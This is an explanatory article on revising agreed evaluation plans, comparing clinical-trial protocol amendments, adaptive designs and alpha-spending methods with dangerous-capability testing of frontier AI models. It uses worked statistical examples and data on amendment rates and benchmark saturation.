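# Revising an agreed evaluation plan: adaptive designs, amendments and change control from clinical trials to frontier AI

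## What an agreed evaluation plan fixes, and what puts it under pressure

An evaluation plan is a written agreement on which tests an AI model will take, how evaluators will run and score them, and which results lead to which decisions. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test mainly for severe hazards such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. They agree the plan with a reviewer, often a testing institute, which is a government or independent body that evaluates AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The older equivalent in medicine is the protocol, which a clinical trial's sponsor writes before the trial starts. It sets out who will receive which treatment, what the investigators will measure and how they will analyse it. Regulators have long had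 rules on how a sponsor may change the protocol once the trial is under way.

The practice is new in AI. Anthropic published the first company policy on testing for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these policies. Consistent testing methods are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency sought comments on its draft guidance until March 2026.

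### The parts of a plan

A plan starts from a broad danger, which developers and outside experts turn into a scenario. They then look for the steps at which an attacker would fail without help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives laboratory skill as an example. If experts believe that novices who attempt a biological attack would fail in the laboratory, the tests should measure whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. The paper describes tests of increasing cost. The cheapest compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding test measures the missing skill directly. The most expensive gives novices a simulated version of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and compares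 how often each group succeeds.

The plan should also cover the test conditions, including the harness and elicitation, because both affect the score. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model prompts and tools, runs it and collects its answers. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to record how much reasoning they allowed the model and whether its safeguards were on. They should also tune their prompts on different tasks from those that produce the reported score. The Network recommends the same care in scoring. Counting a task as solved if any of ten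 attempts succeeds measures something different from averaging the ten. Where another AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks.

Finally, the plan ties scores to decisions. A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which the plan requires a different decision or stronger safeguards. Companies tend to state thresholds in words, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. No test measures that ability directly, so the plan also needs a cut-off score as a proxy. Developers may base this score on the performance of human experts. A false clearance happens when evaluators declare a model below a threshold that it has in fact reached.

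### Why agree before there are results

The company that tests a model usually also wants to release it. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step procedure for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues compare this position to a drug maker's. A developer can report only the tests on which its model does well, or pick the scoring method that makes the results look best. In medicine, the same incentive led companies to hide evidence that drugs did not work or had side effects, and most jurisdictions now require sponsors to register their methods and planned analysis before a trial.

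The problem can arise without anyone cheating. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number shown beforehand pulls a language model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other defensible choices. Some combinations gave a strong effect like the one seen in people, some gave none, and some gave the reverse. An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so an evaluator can try many combinations and publish one without leaving a trace of the others. Vaccaro argues that this low cost is the reason to register experiments in advance, because expense no longer limits the search. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that such cheap experiments make advance registration pointless.

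The International Network calls preregistration best practice. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they start work with the model. An agreed plan also requires a second party's consent to any change, so neither the developer nor the reviewer can move the cut-off score alone after seeing whether the model passed. Company practice can fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gave one developer 25% for outside vetting of its test methods. The developer took external advice "as deemed appropriate", while the review's standard was that outsiders validate the methods.

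Agreeing a plan in advance is meant to prevent post hoc rationalisation, which is changing the plan or its interpretation after seeing results so as to reach a preferred conclusion. Interpretation can matter as much as wording. Anthropic (2026) found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. The company could not tell whether some models that had clearly come close to a threshold had passed it. It applied the stricter safeguards in those cases, but a company that wanted to avoid them could have used the same ambiguity to justify doing so.

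### Three pressures to change the plan

A plan that nobody could change would rule out rationalisation of the text, and it would soon be out of date.

**Better elicitation.** The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as protection against underestimating a model. Elicitation techniques keep improving after the parties have signed the plan. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better prompts or tools may bring out an ability months after release that could not be reached at release, and suggests leaving a margin for this or giving results an expiry date. The plan's other terms, such as deadlines, can also limit elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline because its teams were still refining elicitation. Some tests in that period lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling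 several answers and keeping the best).

**Saturation.** A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limit of their ability. It then can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are released before such trials finish. A developer in this position can look for harder tests, but it may also be tempted to raise the cut-off score.

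**Hazards first seen during training.** When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and act over many steps, and Anthropic reports that each new ability brought new risks. The Forum accepts that a new ability may need its own assessment even when the model looks weaker than its predecessors on the standard tests. It adds that some new abilities, such as basic computer use, may not need one if they do not expand what an attacker could do. This distinction is sensible, but a developer in a hurry will find it easy to decide that a new ability needs no assessment.

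### The vocabulary of trials

Each of the main trial terms has a counterpart in safety evaluation.

| Term | In a drug trial | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The written plan of the trial | The evaluation plan |
| Arm | A group of participants who all get the same treatment | A model under one set of conditions, or a group of people who work with it |
| Control group | The arm that gets a placebo or the existing treatment | People who attempt the task without the model. For a change of test, a reference model: an older, already assessed model that evaluators run again to see what the change does to scores |
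| Endpoint | The outcome that decides the trial, such as survival after a year | The score that decides clearance |
| Null hypothesis | The claim that the data must overturn: the drug has no effect | The model is at or above the threshold |
| Significance level | The highest accepted chance of declaring a useless drug effective, often 5% | The highest accepted chance of false clearance |
| Blinding | Participants or investigators do not know who gets which treatment | The people who decide on a change do not know the model's scores |

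The null hypothesis needs the most care. A drug trial is designed to avoid approving a useless drug, so its null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. The null hypothesis of a safety evaluation has to be that the model is dangerous, because the error to avoid is clearing a dangerous model. If evaluators copy the drug trial and start from "the model gives no help", the test guards against false alarms instead. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a simulated attack unaided and 60% complete it with the model. A study with ten people in each arm, analysed with Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, will detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the evaluators would report "no significant effect" for a model that triples the success rate.

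The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement for an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from its thresholds. This change rightly put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is far enough away.

In a hypothetical plan, a developer and a testing institute choose 20 cyberattack tasks. They set the threshold at solving half of all such tasks, and agree to clear a model only if it solves five or fewer of the 20. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, a model at the threshold has a 2.1% chance of solving five or fewer, which is the plan's significance level. Stronger models have a lower chance of being cleared.

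The opposite error, withholding clearance from a model that is below the threshold, is common under this rule. A model that can solve 30% of such tasks fails to get clearance 58% of the time. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) presents this trade-off as unavoidable for any system of safety gates, and recommends fixing the thresholds beforehand so that nobody can tune them to the outcome. It uses "false negative" for letting a risky system through, the reverse of the table's labels. The Forum regards a missed hazard as the more serious error, which is a reason to accept a rule this strict.

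The 2.1% figure also depends on elicitation. If a weak harness cuts the threshold model's success rate from 50% to 35%, the chance of false clearance rises to 25%. Adding tasks at the same significance level would raise it further, because the test would measure the wrong success rate more precisely. Strictly following a plan that specifies an outdated harness can therefore cause the false clearance that the plan is meant to prevent.

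### The same change as correction and as rationalisation

Suppose the new model solves seven of the 20 tasks, two more than the limit for clearance. The developer's staff reread the seven solutions and find that in two of the tasks somebody had left a file with the answer in the test environment. They remove both tasks, count five successes and declare the model cleared. The fault is real, and the International Network lists it as a common one. But the staff checked only the successes. The harness may have crashed on some of the 13 failed tasks, and correcting for that would have weighed against clearance. If the staff can always find two successes to remove, a model at the threshold is cleared whenever it solves seven or fewer tasks. The chance of that is 13.2%, six times what the parties agreed.

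Suppose instead the institute finds the same two files a month earlier, while trying out the tasks on a reference model. It tells the developer, and they agree to drop the same two tasks for the same reason and set a new cut-off before testing the new model. This time the change is a correction, because nobody could know which way it would move the new model's result, and the party that proposed it had no release that depended on that result.

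A fault that comes to light after the results is harder to handle, but people who have not seen the scores can still apply one written criterion to all 20 tasks and then recalculate the cut-off. With 18 tasks left, a limit of five successes would carry a 4.8% chance of false clearance, so the limit has to drop to four, and the model with five would still fail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on evaluations, includes a question about whether the plan stated in advance its criteria for excluding tasks. If this plan had done so, there would be much less to argue about.

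### Three ways of changing a plan

An *adaptation rule* specifies, before anyone sees the data, which results will change the design and how. It usually takes effect at an interim look, an analysis made before all the planned data are in. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body in which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, covers only changes that the protocol specifies before the trial begins. In Vaccaro's version for AI, evaluators switch to harder tasks from a backup set if a model gets more than 90% of the pilot tasks right. ICH warns that even with a rule written in advance, the chance of a false positive can more than double if sponsors adjust a trial's size to the effect seen so far and the final analysis does not account for this. ICH also does not want sponsors to follow every rule blindly. For example, a sponsor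 may plan to continue with the more effective of two doses, then find them equally effective, with an unexpected safety problem at the higher one. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the sponsor departs from the rule in such a case.

A *change approved in advance* follows a practice from medical device regulation. A regulator approves a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the method for testing each, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again. In an AI evaluation, the plan might let the developer adopt a new version of the harness once a reference model scores at least as high with it as with the old one. The change does not depend on a particular result from the model under test.

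An *amendment* is a change that the plan did not provide for and that goes through an approval procedure. ICH excludes amendments from its definition of adaptive design, and gives the example of a monitoring committee that proposes to alter the protocol after unexpected interim results. A hazard first seen in training will often require an amendment, because nobody can write a rule for a danger they haven't thought of. Trial sponsors often amend their protocols, so a request for an amendment is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But requests tend to arrive after somebody has seen some results, and the reviewer needs to know who has seen which results. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to document and explain any departure from the plan in the final report. An amendment also requires the reviewer's consent before the change takes effect. The parties can agree in advance to a ratchet rule,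 which lets them make the plan stricter but not looser.

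## How often agreed plans are changed, and why

Drug companies amend most of their trial protocols at least once. The most complete figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research centre in Boston, which has collected data from companies in three large studies. Evaluation plans for frontier models are too new to have a similar record. But researchers have measured how quickly AI tests saturate, which gives some idea of how often a plan will need new tests.

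### Three studies of trial amendments

*Measuring the Incidence, Causes, and Repercussions of Protocol Amendments* (Getz, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) used data from 17 companies on 3,410 protocols approved between 2006 and 2008. It found an average of 2.3 amendments per amended protocol and classed a third of amendments as avoidable. *The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (Getz, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2016) used data supplied in 2015 by 15 drug companies and contract research organisations (firms that run trials for drug companies), and found that 57% of protocols had at least one substantial amendment. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reported that this share had risen to 76%, with a mean of 3.3 amendments.

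| | 2011 study | 2015 data | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 3,410 | 836 | 950 |
| Amendments analysed | 3,596 | 984 | 2,188 |
| What counted as an amendment | Any change that needed internal approval, then approval by an ethics committee or regulator | The same, but only for changes that applied worldwide | Worldwide changes that needed approval by both a regulator and an ethics committee; companies also reported changes for single countries |
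| Share of protocols amended | Nearly 60% | 57% | 76% |
| Published mean | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Share judged avoidable | About a third | 45% | 23% |

The published means are easy to misread because they exclude protocols with no amendments. The 2015 data contain 984 amendments across 836 protocols, or 1.2 per protocol. The published mean of 2.1 counts only the 57% of protocols that had an amendment. The same calculations for the 2024 study give 2.3 amendments per protocol and 3.0 per amended protocol, neither of which matches the published 3.3. Accounts also differ on which amendments the 3.3 includes. Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023), a column by the study's lead author, describes it as a count of substantial amendments, while CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* describes it as covering amendments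 of any type.

Amendments per protocol roughly doubled between the second and third studies, from 1.2 to 2.3, but some of the increase may come from including amendments that applied to only one country. The rise may have stopped since then. WCG's *Protocol Amendments in Practice* (2026), a presentation by a clinical trial services company, gives newer Tufts figures for Phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval. Those completed between 2023 and 2025 averaged 3.4 substantial amendments, compared with 3.5 in the 2024 study.

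### Recorded causes

In the first study, companies attributed 19.5% of amendments to new safety information, 18.6% to requests from regulators, 18.4% to changes in the sponsor's strategy, 11.3% to design flaws and 9% to trouble recruiting participants (Getz, *Protocol Amendments*, 2011). Design flaws and recruitment trouble were among the top reasons in the 2015 data. Only 16% of changes in that study came from a regulator's request, and 35% of the changes made by amendments corrected typographical errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016). By the 2024 study, regulators' requests and changes of strategy had become the leading causes.

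The companies themselves decided which amendments were avoidable. They generally classed design errors and recruitment trouble as avoidable, and new safety data and regulators' requests as unavoidable. In the first study they also classed changes in a trial's objectives as unavoidable, although sponsors may have chosen to make them. Regulators can also request changes because a trial was poorly designed. The fall in avoidable amendments from 45% to 23% may therefore reflect better planning, different labelling, or both.

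Most of these causes have a counterpart in AI evaluation. New safety information corresponds to a hazard first seen in training, and a testing institute may ask for another test, as a regulator would. Design flaws include broken tasks and ambiguous scoring rules. Recruitment trouble matters when a plan includes a study with human novices. A developer might also change strategy halfway through testing and give the model web access. That may be a legitimate product decision, but it changes what the plan has to test, and the reviewer should not treat it as unavoidable.

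### Cost and delay

In the first study, the mean direct cost of an amendment was $453,932. The median was $72,300, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Diagnosing Protocol Amendment Experience to Drive Clinical Trial Performance*, so a few very expensive amendments pulled up the mean. In the 2015 data, the median was $141,000 for Phase II trials, which are smaller and earlier, and $535,000 for Phase III. Those estimates are based on 52 protocols. WCG cites nearly $1 million per Phase III amendment, but Clarivate, a data company, reported at the time that a figure of that size in the 2015 data was the cost for a whole trial.

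Little of this cost carries over to AI. In the first study, 58% of it was higher fees for the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials, and another 24% went to contractors. A developer that changes an automated test pays for staff time, computation and rerunning a reference model.

In the 2024 study, an average of 260 days passed between seeing the need for an amendment and the last ethics committee's approval. Applied Clinical Trials also gives a later starting point for this period, the company's final internal approval, which would make the full delay longer. For 215 of those days, the first committee had approved the new version and the last had not, so sites in the same trial could be working under different protocols. Some sites kept recruiting patients under the old version, while others postponed or suspended enrolment. Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the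 trial.

The difference between the two averages, about 45 days, is the time before the first committee approves. Joshi (2023), in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, gives a similar figure for Britain, where the Health Research Authority took an average of 48 days to approve a substantial amendment and one day for a non-substantial one. Most of the 260 days is therefore spent collecting further approvals, in Phase III trials that average 120 sites in 14 countries. A developer working with one testing institute would avoid most of that delay, though they would still need time to reach a decision.

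The developer and the institute could also end up working under different versions of the plan. Suppose that in the 20-task plan described earlier, the developer runs ten tasks on a new harness while the institute runs the other ten on the old one, which cuts the threshold model's success rate from 50% to 35%. The chance of false clearance rises from the agreed 2.1% to 8.2%. They can prevent this by starting each amendment between models, so that all of a model's tests use the same version of the plan.

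### What company data leave out

Companies volunteered for the Tufts studies. For the 2024 study, Tufts asked them for a random sample of protocols, and the companies collected and coded the data themselves. Two of that study's five authors work for participating companies and hold financial interests in them. None of this makes the counts wrong, but a company has a reason to describe its amendments as unavoidable.

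The studies also can't show how much delay an amendment causes. In the 2015 data, trials with a substantial amendment took about three months longer than trials without one. But amended trials tend to be larger and more complex, with nearly 25% more endpoints in the 2024 study, so they would probably take longer even without an amendment.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns post hoc rationalisation, because the Tufts figures do not show how many amendments sponsors made after seeing outcome data. They show only the timing relative to the first patient's first visit, and about a quarter of substantial amendments in the 2024 study came before it. CenterWatch reports that 56% of amendments changed the trial's objectives and 43% changed the statistical analysis plan. Sponsors could make such changes to rescue a disappointing result, but they could also make them in good faith before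 any results exist.

Publicly funded trials change just as often. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 100 British trials and found 846 changes to the methods, spread across 90 of the trials. About 41% were clarifications of existing wording. Of the changes with usable dates, 45% came in the first year after ethical approval. The trial teams gave a reason for only 204 changes (24%), and only five of those were due to new safety data. Some trials that reported no changes had several versions of the protocol on file. Readers therefore often can't find out why a plan changed, or sometimes whether it changed. AI evaluators could easily avoid this by keeping a public log with a reason for every change.

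### How quickly AI tests expire

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest level observed on it.

Their index is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores. They divide this gap by its standard error, an estimate of how much it could vary by chance, to get a ratio R. The index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and close to 0 when it is large. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

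Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 86%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The standard error is then about 10 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which makes the benchmark look saturated. With all 400 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the index 0.05, so the benchmark would not look saturated even though the scores are the same.

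On the paper's preferred setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or nearly half, were saturated. Using the full number of questions instead left only 18% of benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The "nearly half" figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

The sample consists mainly of general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the index measures whether a test separates the leading models, so the result is also not a count of expired safety tests. A clearance decision needs a test that can show a model is below a threshold. If every model solves about 10% of a set of cyberattack tasks, the index will be high because the test doesn't separate them, but the test may still support clearance. The index can be low when all the top models are well past the threshold, for example if they score between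 85% and 95% on a large test.

Choosing recent benchmarks doesn't reliably avoid saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated, but this follows partly from the saturation formula, because more questions shrink the standard error. Neither keeping the questions private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable, mainly because they were newer. Privacy may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping answers out of training data, but these results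 give developers little reason to expect it to keep a test useful for long.

### Which changes to budget for

In the same study, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. If the five developers they name had published all of them, each would have issued one about every four months. This only approximates the time between models, because some reports may cover minor models or come from other developers. At that pace, an amendment that took 260 days would take effect after two more models had come out. An approval that took 48 days would fit between two models but use up two-fifths of the time between them.

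*Saturated tests* are the clearest case for a budget. Suppose a plan relies on eight tests, each with a 43% chance of saturating within two years, independently of the others and at a steady rate. Each test then has about a 9% chance of saturating in any four-month period, and there is a 53% chance that at least one will. The real pattern is probably less even, since one much stronger model can saturate several tests at once. The parties should have replacement tests ready in advance. They should also prepare for harness updates, which they can expect with nearly every new model.

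The parties should also reserve time for *requests from the reviewer*, because regulators' requests often lead to amendments in trials. They can't write a test for a *new hazard* in advance, but they can decide who will assess the hazard and how soon.

*Design errors* are better fixed before the plan is signed. Many trial changes are early clarifications, which suggests that people find problems when they first try to follow the protocol. Running the whole evaluation plan on a reference model would expose many of these problems before anyone has a result to protect.

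Six of 11 drug companies in a Tufts survey had begun to budget for roughly two amendments per study. But staff at a British hospital trust told Joshi that teams sometimes rushed their initial application because they knew they would have to amend it later. To avoid encouraging this, an AI evaluation plan should reserve time for particular kinds of change, such as replacing a saturated test, rather than for amendments in general. It should require a full amendment when a developer changes its own strategy.

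## Setting an error budget for repeated looks at the results

Test results often arrive in batches, and a developer may want a decision before the last batch is in. If the plan provides for interim looks, deciding early doesn't require an amendment. But each look adds another chance of getting the result someone wants by luck. Trial statisticians therefore fix the total chance of error in advance and divide it among the looks.

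### Why repeated looks raise the chance of error

Suppose a drug has no effect and investigators test it at the 5% level. If they analyse the data at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969. With ten looks it is about 19%, and if investigators keep testing indefinitely as data accumulate, they are certain to find a false positive eventually.

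The case of two looks shows where the extra error comes from. Let Z₁ be the standardised result after half the data, which follows a standard normal distribution if the drug does nothing. The investigators declare an effect if Z₁ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise they collect the second half. If Y is the standardised result of the second half on its own, the result for all the data is

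Z₂ = (Z₁ + Y) / √2.

A trial that narrowly misses significance at the first look is more likely to give a false positive at the second. If Z₁ was 1.5, Z₂ exceeds 1.96 whenever Y exceeds 1.27, which has a probability of 10%. If Z₁ was 0, the chance of a false positive at the second look is only 0.6%. Averaged over all the first-look results that let the trial continue, the second look adds 3.3 percentage points, for a total of 8.3%. Two looks at entirely separate data would give a higher total, 9.75%, because here both looks include the first half of the data and their errors overlap.

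### Boundaries for a fixed number of looks

In a group sequential design, the sponsor decides in advance how many times to look at the results and sets a boundary for each look. The trial stops early if the result crosses the boundary. For five looks, the simplest safe choice is to test at the 1% level each time. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap in data between looks.

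Pocock (1977) calculated the constant boundary that uses the full 5%. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) proposed a boundary that is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. For five evenly spaced looks and a total error of 5%, counting effects in either direction, the boundaries are:

| Look | Pocock: Z must exceed | Equivalent significance level | O'Brien-Fleming: Z must exceed | Equivalent significance level |
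|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but sets a stricter threshold for the final analysis. A final p-value of 0.03 would count as significant in a trial with a single analysis, but not under Pocock's boundary. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a sponsor using Pocock's boundary must allow for a trial about 21% larger than one with a single analysis. With O'Brien-Fleming, the increase is about 3%.

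Many other ways to divide the error budget are equally valid. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes the standard choices as heuristics that control the error but do not optimise anything, although they remain the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms.

### Spending error as the data come in

These boundaries assume that the looks happen on schedule. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed this restriction with an alpha spending function, named after the usual symbol for the significance level. It states how much of the total error the investigators may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. The version that resembles O'Brien-Fleming, which *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) applies to simulated trials, is

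α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 for a total error of 5%. The version that resembles Pocock is α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t). Five evenly spaced looks spend the 5% as follows:

| Share of data in hand | O'Brien-Fleming type: spent at this look | Total so far | Pocock type: spent at this look | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.48% | 1.48% |
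| 40% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 1.14% | 2.62% |
| 60% | 0.95% | 1.14% | 0.93% | 3.54% |
| 80% | 1.70% | 2.84% | 0.78% | 4.32% |
| 100% | 2.16% | 5.00% | 0.68% | 5.00% |

At each look, the statistician sets the boundary so that the chance of crossing it for the first time equals the part of the error budget allotted to that look. The calculation uses only past and current looks, so the statistician doesn't need to know when the next one will be. If the second look comes when half the data are in, instead of 40%, the total error allowed by then is 0.56% instead of 0.19%, and the statistician calculates the boundary from the new total.

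The results must not be the reason for moving a look. An evaluator who adds a look because the running score is close to the boundary is choosing a moment when chance already favours crossing it, so the total error rate can exceed 5%.

### A 200-task suite in four batches

Suppose the developer and the testing institute from the earlier example now have 200 cyberattack tasks. The threshold is still solving half of all such tasks, and they accept a 5% chance of false clearance. They run the tasks in four batches of 50 and may clear the model after any batch. Only a low score leads to clearance, so the whole 5% applies to low scores.

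If they apply a 5% test to the running total after each batch, they clear the model at the cut-offs in the second column below. Each test alone would clear a threshold model at most 5% of the time, but the tests together clear it 9.4% of the time. The last two columns use an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, with exact probabilities that assume the tasks are independent and equally hard.

| Tasks run | 5% test at every look: clear at | Chance of false clearance so far | With an error budget: clear at | Chance of false clearance so far |
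|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 or fewer solved | 3.2% | 11 or fewer solved | 0.005% |
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 6.3% | 36 or fewer | 0.33% |
| 150 | 64 or fewer | 8.2% | 62 or fewer | 2.1% |
| 200 | 87 or fewer | 9.4% | 87 or fewer | 4.5% |

The final cut-off of 87 is the same as for a single test of all 200 tasks, so the early looks do not disadvantage the developer here. This is partly luck, because scores are whole numbers and a single test with a cut-off of 87 has an error rate of only 3.8%. The permitted rate is 5%, which leaves some error for the earlier looks.

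Stopping early greatly reduces the number of tasks needed for a weak model. A model that can solve 30% of such tasks has a 14% chance of being cleared after the first batch and a 92% chance of being cleared by the end of the second. For this model, the evaluators run an average of 97 tasks instead of 200. With the Pocock type of budget, they could clear a model that solved 17 of the first 50 tasks.

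A look can also include fewer tasks than planned. If the harness fails and only 90 tasks are complete at the second look, the total error budget up to that point falls from 0.56% to 0.35%, and the cut-off becomes 31 of 90. This adjustment works only if the missing tasks are a random selection. If the harness crashes mainly on long tasks that the model would have failed, or would have solved, the remaining 90 don't represent the suite.

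Each batch must be a random sample for the same reason. Suppose the developer happens to run the hardest tasks first, and a model at the threshold can solve only 25% of them. The chance of false clearance after the first batch then rises from 0.005% to 38%. The plan should therefore fix a random task order, drawn by the institute, before the model is available.

### Stopping when clearance is unlikely

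A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little prospect of showing an effect. In the 200-task plan, the parties might agree to stop without clearing the model if it solves 50 or more of the first 100 tasks, because it could then solve at most 37 of the other 100 and still be cleared. This rule stops 54% of tests of a threshold model. It also stops 2.7% of tests of a model that can solve 40% of the tasks, so a few models below the threshold lose their chance of clearance.

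A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. If it is binding, the evaluators must stop when the model meets the condition. Some threshold models that would have been cleared at a later look are then never cleared. This lowers the chance of false clearance, so the statistician can loosen the clearance cut-offs. If the rule is non-binding, the statistician calculates the cut-offs as if it did not exist, so the evaluators may ignore it without raising the chance of false clearance above the error budget. ICH recommends non-binding rules because a decision to stop usually depends on more than the main result, and because ignoring a binding rule invalidates the error calculation. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Rerhou Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025) reports that the working group that drafted E20 agreed on this easily.

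In the 200-task plan, a binding rule would reduce error by only about 0.1 percentage points. That is too little to raise any of the cut-offs, so the parties would give up their freedom to continue without gaining anything.

The plan needs to define what a futility stop means. Otherwise, a developer could call the test inconclusive, wait a week and start again with 200 new tasks. If the first failure does not count, two full attempts give a threshold model an 8.8% chance of clearance. A futility stop should therefore count as a failure to clear, and any repeat on the same model should count as a further look with its own share of the error budget.

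### Early stopping makes the estimate too favourable

Trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the drug's effect, because they stop when the data happen to look extreme. In a safety evaluation, stopping early for clearance makes the model look weaker than it is. If the evaluators clear a model with a true success rate of 30% after the first batch of 50 tasks, it has solved 11 or fewer, and the average score in such cases is 20%. Averaged over all the points at which this model could be cleared, the estimate is 29%, so the overall bias is small. But a reader who sees "cleared after 50 tasks, success rate 20%" would underestimate this model's true rate by 10 percentage points.

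ICH wants sponsors to plan methods that correct the estimate and its confidence interval for the interim looks. When a trial stops early, it also asks them to report one analysis of the data available at the time of the decision and another that includes the data that arrived later. A marked difference between the two needs investigating.

AI evaluators have an easier remedy. They can usually run the remaining tasks after clearing the model, and they should publish the full score as the estimate of ability. The extra tasks also help with another problem ICH raises, that a trial stopped early provides less information about side effects and subgroups. Fifty mixed cyberattack tasks may include only three or four on industrial control systems, and a model could be strong in that area but weak in the rest.

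### What drug regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2019 guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, has four main principles: sponsors should control the chance of false conclusions, estimate the effect reliably, plan the adaptations in full and protect the conduct of the trial. Protecting the conduct of the trial includes limiting what observers can work out from a change. For instance, according to GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a sponsor that enlarges a trial after an interim look can tell hospitals that recruitment is not yet complete instead of giving them the new target. Anyone who knows the new target and the rule used to set it could calculate the interim result.

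ICH's E20 draft followed in June 2025, five and a half years after the FDA guidance, as *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025) notes. It covers the same four principles and adds that an adaptive trial must fit into the wider development programme and not replace earlier studies. Before the trial starts, ICH expects the sponsor to specify and justify:

- the number and timing of interim looks
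- the type of adaptation and the rule that governs it
- the statistical methods for the interim and final analyses
- the measures that keep interim results confidential.

Only people independent of the sponsor, normally the members of a data monitoring committee, should see unblinded interim results. ICH accepts small shifts in the timing of a look, for example to fit the committee's meetings. It expects very persuasive results before a trial stops early for success, and it wants sponsors to keep adaptations few and simple. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) similarly warned in 2007 that too many adaptations make a trial exploratory.

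Independence is the hardest of these requirements to apply to AI. A developer that runs the tests on its own computers can see every result as it arrives. It might then change the prompts between batches, or find a technical reason to pause. Letting the institute run the batches and announce only "cleared" or "continue" would be closer to trial practice. The developer would still learn from "continue" that the model scored above the cut-off, but not by how much.

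#### Is E20 final?

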